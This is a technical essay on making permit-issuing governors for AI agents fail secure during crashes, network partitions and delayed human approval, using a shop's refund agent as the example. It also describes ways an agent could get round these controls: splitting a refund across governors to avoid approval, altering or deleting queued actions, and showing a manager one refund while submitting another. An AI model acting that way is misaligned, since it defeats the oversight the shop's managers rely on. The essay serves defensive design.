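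A key prevents a retry from paying the same refund twice, but it doesn't authorise the retry. If the original request never reached the payment company, the retry is the only payment, and the facts may have changed since the governor approved it. For example, a manager may have discovered that the order is fraudulent. If the company has no record of the refund, the executor should obtain a new PERMIT before it resends the request with the original key. Until the outcome is known, the governor should defer any other payment on the order, including store credit.

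Some tools offer neither a lookup nor an idempotency key. An email server, for instance, may accept a message and lose the connection before confirming it. The shop can probably tolerate sending an apology twice, but if a bank transfer goes through such a tool, a person has to check the account before anyone tries again.

### The order of a restart

A governor should not accept requests as soon as its process is running, because it may not yet have the facts it needs to answer them. A safe order is:

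1. Check the storage, including the decision log and the records of used and revoked permits.
2. Load the policy and confirm that it is the current version.
3. Find payments with unknown outcomes, and either resolve them or count them as spent.
4. Rebuild the day's total and the refund histories.
5. Accept new requests, gradually at first.
6. Return to the actions that were waiting before the crash.

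If the governor accepted requests before finding the unknown payments, its daily total would be too low and it could approve refunds beyond the $2,000 limit. The executors need no special instructions during the restart, because they refuse any request without a valid permit.

Google Cloud describes a similar order of recovery after a power failure at a UK data centre on 20 October 2026. Power returned to the data halls at 08:20 local time, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed repair. Engineers held back services that would have interfered, verified the storage, and then began to readmit traffic at 11:45. Some customers waited longer as a result, which Google accepted to avoid losing data.

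If the executor's disk fails at 10:00 and the operator restores a backup from 09:00, permits used during that hour will look unused. If permits are valid for 60 seconds and the clock error is at most half a second, the executor can wait 61 seconds before accepting any permit, by which time all the old ones will have expired. The operation keys don't expire that quickly, so the shop has to rebuild the missing ones from the payment company's records.

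### Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025, a policy-checking service at Google crashed worldwide and made many of the company's products unavailable. Ventrata, whose web checkout and payments were disrupted during the outage, reproduces Google's incident report in full on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Willison (2025) quotes the report's account of the cause.

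The service, called Service Control, checks whether each request to Google's APIs is authorised and within its quota. It runs separately in each region, with its own database of policies. On 29 May, Google added a new type of quota check and released the code region by region. The faulty part didn't run during the release, because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it.

Such a change came on 12 June at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, with some fields left blank by mistake. Google's databases copied it to every region within seconds. The new code had no error handling for a missing value, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Releasing the code gradually gave no protection, because the data that triggered the fault reached every region at once.

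Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions soon recovered. In us-central1, one of the largest regions, many copies of Service Control restarted together without randomised backoff and overloaded the database they all had to read. The engineers had to limit how quickly copies could start and send some traffic to other databases, and full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

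Other products took longer. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the effects lasted from just before 11 a.m. until after 6 p.m. GitLab, which hosts software projects, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption to its own services in its *Incident Review* (2025).

Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check fails. In its reference documentation, Google also requires callers that request quota to fail open on four kinds of server error, and warns that the service may produce these errors deliberately to keep callers from depending on it.

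Failing open makes sense for a quota. If the check is down for an hour, some customers use more than their allowance, and Google can correct this afterwards. But the shop may never recover money it pays out during such an hour. The reason for failing open therefore doesn't apply to a governor that approves payments, although it may apply to one that only limits how often an agent looks up orders.

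Google's guidance for permission checks differs from its guidance for quota. When a caller checks whether an operation may proceed, Google Cloud advises reusing the result for 60 seconds, and for much longer if the service is failing. This suits a customer who makes thousands of similar requests, but a permit for one refund does not mean the next one is allowed.

Isolating the checks from each other helps agent governors too, as long as each check fails secure. If the rules for store credit run in their own process and that process crashes, the governor can return outage denials for store credit and still decide on refunds.

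A design like Fatmi's is particularly vulnerable to a bad policy spreading this way, because it requires every copy of the governor in an organisation to use the same policy version. A faulty policy then reaches all the copies together, so having extra ones gives no protection. The operator can reduce the risk by first loading each new policy in a separate test process. Fatmi's design can re-evaluate recorded actions under a new policy without executing them, so the test can use real requests from the day before. A policy with blank fields would then probably crash the test process instead of the governor.

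Google's off-switch would need a change before a governor could use it safely. Switching off a rule that allows refunds only causes more denials, but switching off the rule against double refunds lets double refunds through. A governor's switch should therefore deny every action the disabled rule covers.

The outage also disabled the system Google uses to report outages, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud. The shop would make the same mistake if it relied on an agent to email the operator when something broke, because the email would need a permit that a crashed governor could not issue.

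## Network partitions

In a network partition, every component keeps running, but some can't reach one another, and each has only the information it had when it lost contact. After a crash, by contrast, the other components can wait for the failed one to restart. Which actions can safely continue during a partition depends on which connection has failed.

### Between the agent and the governor

The agent still has its proposal for the $120 refund, and perhaps a permit that arrived before the connection failed. The governor keeps the rules and the day's total, and can still answer other agents.

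The agent can continue any work that has no outside effects, such as drafting a reply to the customer. It can also use a permit it already has, because the executor itself checks the permit. It can't start any action that needs a new decision, although a component on its side of the partition may hold the action until contact returns.

The governor may not detect a network partition, because an agent that has been cut off looks the same as one with nothing to propose. To recognize a partition, an operator needs the agents to send a regular signal even when idle.

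### Between the governor and the executor

If agents carry permits from the governor to the executor, refunds don't stop immediately when the governor and executor lose their connection. But the executor stops receiving revocations and rule changes, and the governor stops receiving reports of payments.

The executor still has the governor's public key, its own record of used permits and the last policy version it received. It can honour unexpired permits if the operator has accepted the risk of a delayed revocation. If the rules change during the partition, new permits carry a policy version the executor has never seen, and a simple equality check refuses them all. If the versions are numbered in order, a genuine permit with a higher number proves that the rules have changed. The executor can then treat that number as the latest version and refuse permits with lower ones.

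The governor can keep issuing permits as long as it counts each one as spent. It must not return money to the budget just because a payment report is late. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a budget covers two payments, one each for workers A and B. B makes its payment. A also sends one, but the network loses the reply, so the controller declares A dead and returns its payment to the budget. B spends the returned money, and then A's original payment completes. The budget has now paid for three payments, and no timeout is long enough to rule this out.

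### Between the governor and its policy store or replicas

Operators often run several copies of a governor, called replicas, which exchange rules and totals. A replica that loses contact with the others, or with the store that holds the policy, still answers requests. Its permits have genuine signatures, so if a manager has tightened the rules since the replica lost contact, neither the agent nor the executor can tell.

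A replica cut off by a partition can still give some correct answers. If its records show that an order has already had a refund, a second refund is forbidden whatever has happened elsewhere, because a refund history only grows. The same is true once the day's total has reached the limit. The replica can therefore keep denying refunds on these grounds. At worst, a manager has loosened the rules in the meantime and the denial is unnecessary.

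A replica isolated by a partition cannot check whether the facts behind a PERMIT have changed. Another replica may have refunded the same order or used up the daily limit. The isolated replica must therefore stop issuing PERMITs unless something guarantees that those facts have not changed. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists reading shared state consistently as a challenge for any governor, since many agents update that state at once.

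### Between the governor and the human approver

The governor has everything it needs for ordinary decisions, so refunds within the limits continue. Refunds that need a manager's approval have to wait, because a missing reply doesn't count as approval.

The manager may have approved a refund just before the connection failed, and may believe that the customer has her money. If the approval reaches the governor two hours later, the shop may already have sent her a replacement coffee grinder. An agent can still have permission to use a tool after the approval for a particular case has become invalid. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a controller that compares the approval with the current case just before sending the action. To make that comparison, the governor needs a record of what the manager approved and the facts at the time.

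A manager who can't reach the governor may also log in to the payment company's website and pay the customer directly. The governor's total then omits this payment, so the agent may pay the customer again later. Emergency overrides need their own rules, and someone has to record any such payment in the governor before the governor handles that order again.

### The CAP theorem

Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, prove a limit on what any design can achieve during a partition. Eric Brewer had proposed it as a conjecture in 2000. Its usual name, the CAP theorem, comes from three properties:

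- Consistency: the system behaves as if one machine handled all requests one at a time, so any request that begins after a change has finished reflects that change.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working machine eventually receives a response.
- Partition tolerance: the system keeps its other guarantees even if the network loses any number of messages.

The theorem states that no system can guarantee all three for data that its users can both read and change.

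The proof also works for governors. Suppose the shop has two, East and West, and the network loses every message between them. A manager uses East to lower the limit per order from $150 to $100. Availability requires East to confirm the change without hearing from West. An agent then asks West for the $120 refund, and availability requires West to answer. West has received the same messages as if the manager had changed nothing, so it gives the same answer, PERMIT. But the change had finished before the request began, so consistency requires a refusal. The same argument applies to the daily total if East pays a refund instead of changing a rule.

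During a partition, a governor therefore can't both answer every request and guarantee that each answer reflects the latest rules and totals. An outage denial doesn't remove this limit, because the theorem requires a correct reply based on the current data, and the denial only reports that no decision is available.

Gilbert and Lynch also prove that the limit holds when every machine has a clock. A machine can use its clock to tell that a message is overdue, but not what the message contained. If the network has a known maximum delay, the machine can also tell when it has lost contact, so it can give current answers whenever the network works and restrict itself only during a partition. Without clocks, a system that always answers can't guarantee current answers even when the network loses nothing, because it can't tell a lost message from a slow one.

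A fail-secure governor gives up availability. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, blocking all agents is the only acceptable default where regulations require the governor's guarantees.

Some work can continue during a partition, because the theorem concerns only data that one side can change while the other reads it. If nobody may change the rules before 10:10, West can apply them correctly until then without asking. If only West may spend a certain $2,500, it can do so without knowing what East has paid.

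### Local governors with dated policy copies

One way to keep agents working is to give each governor a copy of the policy that is valid for a short time. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a governor that runs in protected hardware and confirms its policy with a central authority once per "epoch". In the medical example, an epoch lasts 60 seconds. If t is the current time, t₀ the time of the last confirmation and E the length of an epoch, the rule is:

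t − t₀ > E ⇒ DENY every action

An isolated governor therefore works for up to a minute and then stops all actions until contact returns.

The policy can change during that minute. Sharma calculates that agents taking 500,000 actions per hour could take about 8,194 under an outdated policy before the epoch ended. The new policy might also allow most of those actions, so this is an upper limit on the harm. An emergency signal can force an earlier check, but it can't reach a governor on the far side of a partition.

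Sharma also acknowledges that an attacker who keeps the network down can halt every agent in the affected area, and recommends several independent routes to the central authority. The design is untested in practice. Sharma has no measurements of its speed, and the automated check of its logic covered only 324 distinct states with a single agent.

Dating each governor's copy of the rules limits how old the rules can be, but it doesn't enforce a spending limit that the governors share. Four isolated governors with identical rules could each approve spending up to the full daily limit within a minute.

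### Cached decisions

A governor can also cache and reuse its past decisions. Fatmi allows this, but the preprint's conditions for it conflict during a partition. One passage lets cached decisions be "eventually consistent" (temporarily out of date) provided the system validates them against the action hash. Another makes a cached decision valid only if the policy version and the relevant state have not changed.

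The hash proves only that the action is the same, so a cache that has lost contact with the policy store can't detect whether the policy version has changed. Under the stricter passage, it therefore can't use any stored PERMIT during a partition, while under the looser one it could keep using a PERMIT that a manager has since invalidated.

The stricter condition fits better with Fatmi's requirement that all replicas within a tenant (one customer organisation) use the same rules, because an old PERMIT would break this requirement just as an old copy of the rules would.

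Cached decisions would not help much with refunds, because a stored decision fits one exact action and the shop wants to refund each order only once. They are more useful for actions that agents repeat, such as checking an order's delivery status. They are safe to use during a partition only if the rules are guaranteed to stay the same for a known period.

### Leases

A lease provides that guarantee. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define it as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited time. They designed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server can't change the file without that computer's approval. If the server can't reach the computer, it waits until the lease expires before changing the file. The local copy is therefore never out of date while the lease is valid,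 even during a partition.

Suppose West has a lease on the refund rules until 10:10 and loses contact at 10:02. At 10:03, a manager lowers the limit per order to $100. The change can't take effect until 10:10, so West can correctly approve the $120 refund until then. The CAP theorem still holds, because the shop keeps refunds available by delaying changes to the rules.

In Sharma's design, by contrast, a governor that receives a new policy starts applying it by the end of the current epoch at the latest, without waiting for governors that are cut off. Two governors can therefore apply different rules for up to a minute. Only the lease meets Fatmi's requirement of one policy per tenant.

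A seven-minute wait could be expensive if the manager is trying to stop a fraud. The governors still in contact can reduce the risk by deferring every refund the change affects until 10:10, so that only West could still approve refunds under the old limit.

The holder has to stop using a lease before the server treats it as expired. If the server grants a lease of L seconds, Gray and Cheriton give the time for which the holder can use it as:

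max(0, L − d − ε)

Here d is the time the lease takes to reach the holder, and ε is an allowance for clock error. If d is 0.1 seconds and ε is 0.5 seconds, a 10-second lease is usable for 9.4 seconds.

Gray and Cheriton recommend short leases. Using measurements from a real file system, they calculated that a 10-second lease would cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to 10% of the level without leases, and that longer leases would add little. Their aim was to reduce traffic, but a governor that has to work through a partition needs a longer lease because it can't renew one without contact. If a lease lasts L seconds and the governor renews it every r seconds, the guaranteed working time is only about L − r, because the connection may fail just before a renewal. A 30-minute lease renewed every five minutes guarantees about 25 minutes of work, but a change to the rules may have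 to wait half an hour.

A server that crashes must still honour the leases it granted. Gray and Cheriton say the simplest method is for the server to store the length of the longest lease it has granted and wait that long after a restart before changing anything.

### Whether a lease is explicit permission

One objection to leases is that they allow a refund that nobody in contact with the rest of the system has considered. Fatmi's execution rule requires an evaluation that returns PERMIT for each action, and signing a lease at 10:00 doesn't evaluate a refund that an agent proposes at 10:07.

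The objection applies only if the lease goes to the agent and lets it pay without a further decision, which would make the lease a standing payment key with a time limit. When a governor holds the lease, it makes West's copy of the rules valid and gives West money to allocate, but West still evaluates every refund and signs a permit for each one it approves. Because West's decision, rather than the lease, permits each refund, a lease held by a governor is compatible with the execution rule.

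A lease doesn't treat lost contact as permission if its holder may do no more after losing contact than before. If West may approve up to $2,500 in both cases, the partition gives it no new authority. A rule that let West approve $500 only when it could not reach head office would fail this test, because anyone able to cut the connection could activate that authority. Such a rule is fail-open with a spending cap, even if a manager approved it in advance.

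A lease also has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | In West's lease | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds on western orders only | West could approve store credit or software deployments |
| Ceiling | $2,500, which no other governor may spend | Several governors could spend the same money |
| Expiry | 10:10, less the allowance for delay and clock error | West could apply withdrawn rules indefinitely |
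| Prior approval | Terms that a manager approved and a central key signed before the partition | West could grant authority to itself |

The spending ceiling has to belong to one holder. Zhu and Wang point out that if two workers hold copies of the same narrow authority, both can spend the same last dollar, even though neither copy exceeds its parent's scope.

Each of West's permits should include the lease's number so that the executor can refuse any permit that falls outside the lease's scope or arrives after the lease expires.

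### Four governors and a $10,000 ceiling

Suppose the shop has grown and now has four regional governors, a daily refund ceiling of $10,000 and no limit per order. (These figures are again invented.) One morning, before any refund has gone out, all four lose contact with one another. The result depends on how they enforce the ceiling.

| Method | Most they can pay out | A $3,000 refund at West |
|---|---|---|
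| Each applies the full ceiling | $40,000 | Paid |
| A majority must agree on each refund | $0 | Refused |
| Each has its own share of $2,500 | $10,000 | Refused, although the others have $7,500 |

The first method is less dangerous later in the day but still breaks the ceiling. If n governors share a ceiling C and all know that X has gone out before the partition, the most they can pay in total is:

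X + n(C − X)

With $6,000 already paid, that comes to $22,000.

#### Loss of quorum

The second method uses a quorum, the number of replicas that must agree before the system can decide. The quorum is usually a majority, because two separate groups can't both contain more than half of the replicas. At most one side of a partition can therefore continue, and it can use the whole remaining ceiling.

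With four governors, a majority is three. If one governor loses contact, the other three carry on and the isolated one stops. If the network splits them into two pairs, neither pair can decide anything. A fifth governor would prevent this, since any split of five into two groups leaves at least three on one side.

Fatmi permits this kind of design but requires a governor that has lost its quorum or its leader (the replica that coordinates decisions) to return DENY or DEFER. The governor must never execute the action on the assumption that the other replicas would have agreed. Fatmi's tests ran on a single machine, so they don't show how Faramesh behaves when it loses a quorum.

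#### Splitting the ceiling

Database researchers developed the third method for counters that must stay within a limit. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) treats the distance between a counter and its limit as a set of rights. A counter at 40 that must not fall below 10 has 30 rights, and three replicas can take 10 each. A replica uses its own rights without asking the others. If it runs short, it must refuse the operation or get more rights from another replica. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies the method to a health system's budget and describes such a counter as mostly available during partitions.

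Zhu and Wang argue that components on every side of a partition can keep spending from a shared budget only if each has received an exclusive share beforehand. An isolated governor can't tell whether another has already spent an unassigned dollar. Money in the shop's central reserve is therefore unavailable to any governor that can't reach it.

Equal shares may not suit the shop. If West usually handles the largest refunds, it could hold $4,000 while the others hold $2,000 each, and the $3,000 refund would go through. The governors can also transfer money while they are in contact. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the sender first removes the amount from its share. Each transfer has a single record, which can change only once, from pending to either accepted or cancelled. While the transfer is pending, neither side may spend the money. The receiver gets the money if the transfer is accepted, and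 the sender gets it back if the transfer is cancelled.

Suppose East sends $500 of its $2,500 to West, and the connection fails before West accepts. East now has $2,000, the other three have $2,500 each, and $500 is in transit, so the total is still $10,000. East can't take the $500 back after a timeout, because it can't determine whether West has accepted it. The shop may be unable to use that money until the partition ends.

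An agent might try to get around a small share by requesting $1,500 from West and $1,500 from East. The ceiling would still hold, but the agent would have avoided any manager's approval the shop required for large refunds.

Splitting the money also doesn't stop two governors from refunding the same order. The shop can prevent this by assigning each order to one governor and letting only that governor approve refunds on it. If that governor is unreachable, the customer has to wait, even if another governor has enough money.

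Zhu and Wang support their accounting rules with proofs, a check of small models and experiments in which they crashed two database processes. They did not test a production system, and their guarantees assume that every agent must pass through the controls to reach a payment tool.

For most shops, shares work better than a majority vote on every refund, because an isolated region can keep paying ordinary refunds. Majority voting is better suited to changing the rules and assigning the shares, which happen less often and can usually wait.

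### Reconnection

When messages get through again, the governors have different logs and totals. Each should stay within its old share until these have been reconciled. If West treated the whole $10,000 as available as soon as it reached East, it could spend money the other two had already paid out.

#### Merging the logs

Fatmi requires all decisions within a tenant or "policy namespace" to have a single order, and each record contains the hash of the one before. Four governors that work separately produce four chains, and merging their records into one order would change the hashes. Giving each governor its own namespace avoids the need to merge them. After the partition, the shop can record the last hash of each chain in a central log, which fixes the chains' contents without rewriting them.

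The clocks may be too inaccurate to show the true order of decisions made by different governors. This doesn't matter when the governors have separate shares and separate orders, because no governor's decision depends on another's.

An auditor must re-evaluate each decision under the rules and the share its governor had at the time. In the earlier example, West approved a $120 refund at 10:07, after the manager asked for a $100 limit. That approval looks like a violation unless the log also contains West's lease, which kept the old limit in force until 10:10.

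#### Recounting the totals

The governors should add their separate totals together. Many databases instead resolve conflicts by keeping the latest value, which can conceal overspending. In an example from Zhu and Wang, two isolated replicas each show one unit left in the budget. Each spends it and writes zero. After the merge the counter shows zero, the correct value for one payment, although there were two. If each of the shop's four governors had applied the full ceiling and paid out $4,000, the latest value would be $4,000, but the true total would be $16,000.

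The shop should then compare the sum with the payment company's records, which also include any refunds that managers paid directly. Refunds with an unknown outcome count as spent. If the total exceeds the ceiling, the recount can't recover the money, but the governor can stop further refunds and alert the operator.

#### Ending the leases

When a lease expires, its holder may no longer start new payments, but any payment already on its way isn't cancelled. Suppose West had $2,500, paid out $1,100 and sent another $400 refund whose outcome is unknown. Only the remaining $1,000 can go back into the common budget.

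Zhu and Wang number each generation of a budget share so that old authority can't be used again, a technique called fencing. Before West's money returns to the budget, the executor receives a higher number and refuses any new request with the old one. A request that the executor accepted earlier may still complete, so the $400 stays out of the budget until the payment company confirms what happened to that request. The governors can then receive new shares.

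#### Retrying interrupted actions

An agent that reconnects may try to resend the $400 refund. *Permission to Retry* (Marla and Bhatnagar, 2026) distinguishes permission to send an action, evidence that the action took effect and permission to correct the records. A valid permit for the refund doesn't show that the first attempt failed. If the permit has expired, proof that the first attempt failed doesn't renew it.

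The tests ran recovery methods through scripted histories and checked the results against a record of effects that the recovering program could not see. Retrying with stored permission passed 30 histories, retrying with the same operation key passed 31, and checking permission again before the retry passed 36. Because the histories were scripted, these counts don't show how often each method would fail in practice, but they support the earlier advice to obtain a new PERMIT before resending a payment.

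#### When to resume normal operation

A network may still be losing messages after the first one gets through. For systems that return old data during a partition, Gilbert and Lynch define a guarantee called t-connected consistency. Once the network has delivered every message for longer than a time t, new operations must take account of every operation that finished before that period began.

The shop could adopt this as a target and set t to one minute. The governors would use that minute to exchange logs and totals, and would receive new shares only after finishing. If the connection failed again after 40 seconds, West would return to its old lease, with the same expiry time and whatever remained of its $2,500.

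## The deferral queue

The deferral queue holds actions that are waiting for a decision. These include some refunds, which must wait while the shop's governors reconcile their totals after a partition, and actions that need a manager's approval or a missing fact.

Suppose the shop has already paid out $1,950 today. The $120 refund would then exceed the daily limit, so it has to wait for a manager.

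### What the queue stores

| Field | For the $120 refund | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised action | Refund $120 on this order | Lets the governor decide later without the agent |
| Action hash | Fingerprint of that action | Reveals a change to the stored action |
| Operation key | The refund's request number | Identifies duplicates |
| Reason | Over the daily limit, needs a manager | Determines which events reopen the decision |
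| Deadline | 18:00 today | Ends the wait |
| Dependencies | None, but a confirmation email depends on this refund | Keeps related actions in order |

Fatmi recommends storing a deferred action as a suspended record with its hash, rather than as a long-running workflow. The governor can then evaluate the refund again without re-running the agent's reasoning, because a language model that considered the same complaint three hours later might propose a different refund.

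The queue has to store the action itself, such as a refund, because nobody can recover the action from its hash. Fatmi's portable log records contain only the hash, so an operator who lost the queue could not rebuild it from the log. The operator could still use the log to detect the loss, since every DEFER without a later PERMIT or DENY should have an entry in the queue.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists three things to save when an action is about to take effect: the content of the call, a token that identifies repeats, and a checkpoint of the agent's execution. The checkpoint can restore the agent to an earlier point, but it takes more storage as the agent's context grows. The shop can pay the refund without the agent, so this entry doesn't need a checkpoint.

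### From DEFER to a final decision

In Fatmi's design, three kinds of event can end the wait: a person's approval or rejection, a timeout, and a change in the rules or the facts. The governor doesn't watch for these events, so other software has to trigger the new evaluation. That software should also go through the whole queue every few minutes. Otherwise, if it restarts just as the manager's approval arrives, it may miss the notification and leave an approved refund waiting.

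The following pseudocode handles one entry:

```
reconsider(entry):
    if claim(entry) fails:
        return
    if now > entry.deadline:
        close(entry, DENY, cause = EXPIRED)
        return

    try:
        decision = evaluate(entry.action, current_policy, current_state)
    on any error:
        release(entry)
        return

    if decision is PERMIT or DENY:
        close(entry, decision)
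    else:
        release(entry)
```

The claim prevents two workers from closing the same entry, for example when the approval arrives just as the deadline passes. If the evaluation fails, the refund stays in the queue. This is compatible with the default-deny rule because the refund has not run and a working component still holds it.

After a PERMIT decision, the governor issues a new permit whose validity window starts at that moment, so a refund that has waited three hours still gets its full 60 seconds.

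The new evaluation can also return DEFER, for example if the manager approved refunds up to a total of $2,100 but other refunds have since used up that amount. Fatmi requires a deferred action to resolve to either PERMIT or DENY, so another DEFER has to mean that the wait continues. The entry should keep its original deadline, or repeated deferrals could keep it in the queue forever.

Fatmi doesn't state which decision follows a timeout. Since it must be PERMIT or DENY and nobody has approved the refund, only DENY is fail-secure. The denial needs its own label, "expired", because the rules didn't forbid the refund and the governor may have been working the whole time. An agent that receives this label can tell the customer that nobody has reviewed her request yet, and may propose the refund again.

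### Approval is not a permit

In Fatmi's design, a manager's approval changes the recorded state but doesn't authorise the refund. The governor then evaluates the refund again under the current rules and facts. The invented example below shows why.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | The governor defers the $120 refund |
| 14:40 | The customer phones the shop, and an employee refunds her through the payment company's website and records it |
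| 15:10 | The manager, whose screen still shows the 14:00 request, approves it |
| 15:10 | The governor evaluates the refund again, finds the earlier one and returns DENY |

If the approval were itself a permit, the customer would receive $240. The executor's record of used permits would not stop the second payment, because the employee paid without a permit.

The new evaluation can only detect what is in the shop's records. If the employee forgot to record the refund, or the customer's bank reversed the original charge and the notice hasn't arrived, the governor returns PERMIT and the shop pays twice. The software that gathers facts for the governor should therefore check the order's status with the payment company just before the new evaluation.

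The shop also has to record each approval for one specific refund. If the manager's click set a general fact such as "refunds above the daily limit approved", every refund queued for exceeding that limit would pass at its next evaluation. The record should include the approver, the operation key and the action hash, so that approval of $120 on one order doesn't cover $1,200 or another customer. It should also have an expiry time.

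In Fatmi's worked trace, a deferred email stays deferred if the rules and state are the same, and gets a DENY if the policy is stricter or the state has changed. The trace does not include an approval that leads to a PERMIT.

### Conditions and deadlines in two other designs

In the five-plane architecture, execution resumes where it stopped if the condition attached to a Defer comes true before the deadline. The definition of Defer doesn't require a new evaluation, which is adequate if the condition covers everything that matters. But a condition such as "the manager has approved" would let the refund through at 15:10 even though the customer already had her money.

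If the deadline passes first, the engine often chooses Escalate or Pause. Escalate sends the decision to a person or a more authorised agent and waits for a reply, but its definition sets no deadline. Pause suspends execution until a condition holds, but it can have a timeout, after which execution resumes even if the condition is unmet. A paused payment could therefore go through without approval. This conflicts with the architecture's rule that an action proceeds only if every applicable control affirms it. An implementer should make a timed-out Pause trigger a new evaluation.

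*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for monitoring agents, developed by researchers at the bank Barclays. In one example, a rule requires a manager to approve bank transfers. When an agent calls the transfer tool, the monitor enters a "pending approval" state. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the monitor accepts the sequence. If not, it may report a policy violation, which goes to an escalation process. The description doesn't make clear whether the transfer is held during those 60 seconds. If it isn't, the deadline only determines when somebody learns about an unapproved transfer.

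Unlike a fail-secure governor, MI9 also puts avoiding mistaken stops ahead of catching every violation. Wang and colleagues accept that the monitor will miss some violations when events reach it out of order, but they claim that it will never stop legitimate work by mistake, which they consider the worse error in many cases. "Never" seems too strong, because an approval given after 50 seconds and delivered after 90 would look like a missing one. For a payment that the shop can't recover, the governor should risk stopping legitimate work rather than miss a violation.

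### A standard for delayed approval

Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, specify how a program can ask for a person's consent on another device and collect the answer later. The specification, known as CIBA, covers cases such as a customer who uses a phone to authorise a payment at a shop's terminal. The shop's queue could use it to reach the manager:

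1. The queue's software sends a request to the identity provider, the service that verifies who the manager is.
2. The provider immediately returns an identifier for the request and the number of seconds until it expires. Both are compulsory.
3. The provider contacts the manager's phone, and the manager approves or refuses.
4. The software collects the result. It can ask repeatedly ("poll"), wait for a notification and then ask ("ping"), or receive the full result directly ("push").

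The software doesn't have to keep a connection open while it waits for the manager to answer. If it polls, it must wait at least five seconds between requests unless the provider sets another interval. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* lists the replies it may receive, including "authorization_pending" while the person has not yet answered, "access_denied" for a refusal and "expired_token" when time has run out, so a waiting agent can tell these cases apart.

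In ping mode, the provider doesn't have to notify the client when a request expires, because the client already knows the deadline. Both sides therefore treat silence as a lack of consent. A provider under heavy load can also tell clients when to ask again.

CIBA has two other features that suit an approval queue. A short "binding message" can appear on both devices, so the manager can match the request on the phone to the refund on the screen. An optional user code, known only to the manager and the provider, prevents strangers from filling the manager's phone with requests.

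However, a successful CIBA request produces an access token, which may cover a category of access rather than one exact refund. The agent should never receive that token. The queue's software should treat the result as evidence that the manager approved, record it against the action hash and ask the governor for a new decision.

*OpenID Connect Deferred Token Response Flow 1.0* (Jacobsen and de Oliveira Niero, 2026), an early draft on delayed answers, starts from the problem that ordinary OpenID Connect logins have to finish fairly quickly.

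### Deferred tool calls in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code lets an operator defer tool calls with a hook, a program that runs before each call and returns "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer". If several hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence, followed by "defer", "ask" and "allow".

After a "defer", the call does not run. The agent's turn ends, and the pending call stays in the session's file on disk. The program that started Claude Code can then collect an answer from a person and resume the session, whether a minute or a week later. As in Fatmi's design, the answer leads to a new decision. The same call triggers the hook again, and the hook can allow it, deny it or defer it once more.

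Claude Code sets no deadline for a deferred call. By default, it deletes the session after 30 days, along with the deferred call. This is fail-secure because the call never runs, but an operator who wants a recorded denial has to add a deadline.

Claude Code honours "defer" only when it runs non-interactively and the model makes a single tool call in that turn. If the model makes two calls at once, Claude Code logs a warning, ignores the "defer" and sends the call through its normal permission process, which may allow it. Anthropic designed the feature mainly for questions to the user, where ignoring a "defer" does little harm. An operator whose governor must stop a payment should return "deny" whenever "defer" might not apply.

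When a session resumes, Claude Code also replays text that earlier hooks added to the conversation, but it doesn't run those hooks again, so times and version numbers in the text may be out of date. The hook that makes the new decision should look up the facts itself.

The designs treat the end of the wait differently:

| Design | If the awaited event arrives in time | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
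| Faramesh | The governor evaluates the action again | A timeout resolves the action, and only DENY is fail-secure |
| Five-plane Defer | Execution resumes | The engine evaluates again, often choosing Pause or Escalate |
| MI9's transfer rule | The monitor accepts the transfer | The monitor may report a violation |
| CIBA | The client receives a token | The client receives an error if it asks |
| Claude Code | The hook runs again on resumption | The call stays on disk until the session is deleted |

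### Where to keep the queue

Fatmi allows a system to defer actions during a partition but doesn't specify which component holds them. The proposal never reaches the governor, so the component that holds the refund has to be on the agent's side of the partition.

| Place | Can it accept a refund while the governor is unreachable? | How it can lose the refund | Who could tamper with it |
|---|---|---|---|
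| At the agent | Yes | The agent's machine fails, or someone deletes the session | The agent, if it can write to the same disk |
| At the executor | Yes, if the agent can reach the executor | The executor's disk fails | Anyone who controls the executor |
| In separate durable storage | Only if that storage is still reachable | Several copies would have to fail | Administrators, or anyone who steals their access |

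Tampering with the queue poses limited danger because the queue contains proposals, not permissions. If the agent changes the stored $120 to $1,200, the hash changes, the manager's approval no longer applies, and the governor evaluates the new amount as it would any other proposal. For this to work, the governor must compute the hash itself and keep approvals where the agent can't write. The manager's screen must also show the action that the governor will evaluate, or the agent could show the manager one refund and submit another.

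Deletion is harder to repair. If the agent deletes the entry, nothing unauthorised happens, but the customer never gets her money, and perhaps nobody notices.

A queue at the executor protects entries from the agent, but it keeps held refunds beside the key that can pay them. A bug that treats a waiting entry as permitted therefore pays it immediately. In Fatmi's threat model, tools are also outside the trusted part of the system, as agents are, while the decision log is inside it.

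Separate storage with several copies is the best permanent home. Its access controls can let the agent's wrapper add entries without letting it change or remove them. For times when the wrapper can't reach that storage, it can keep a small queue on its own disk and hand entries over later:

1. The wrapper writes the refund to its disk and waits for the disk to confirm.
2. It reports DEFER to the agent. If the write fails, it reports an outage denial instead.
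3. When contact returns, it sends the refund to the durable queue.
4. It deletes its own copy only after the durable queue has confirmed the entry.

If the network loses that confirmation, the wrapper sends the refund again, and the durable queue matches the operation key to the existing entry. If the wrapper's machine is destroyed before the handover, the refund is lost despite the reported DEFER. An operator who can't accept that risk should report an outage denial until the durable queue has the entry.

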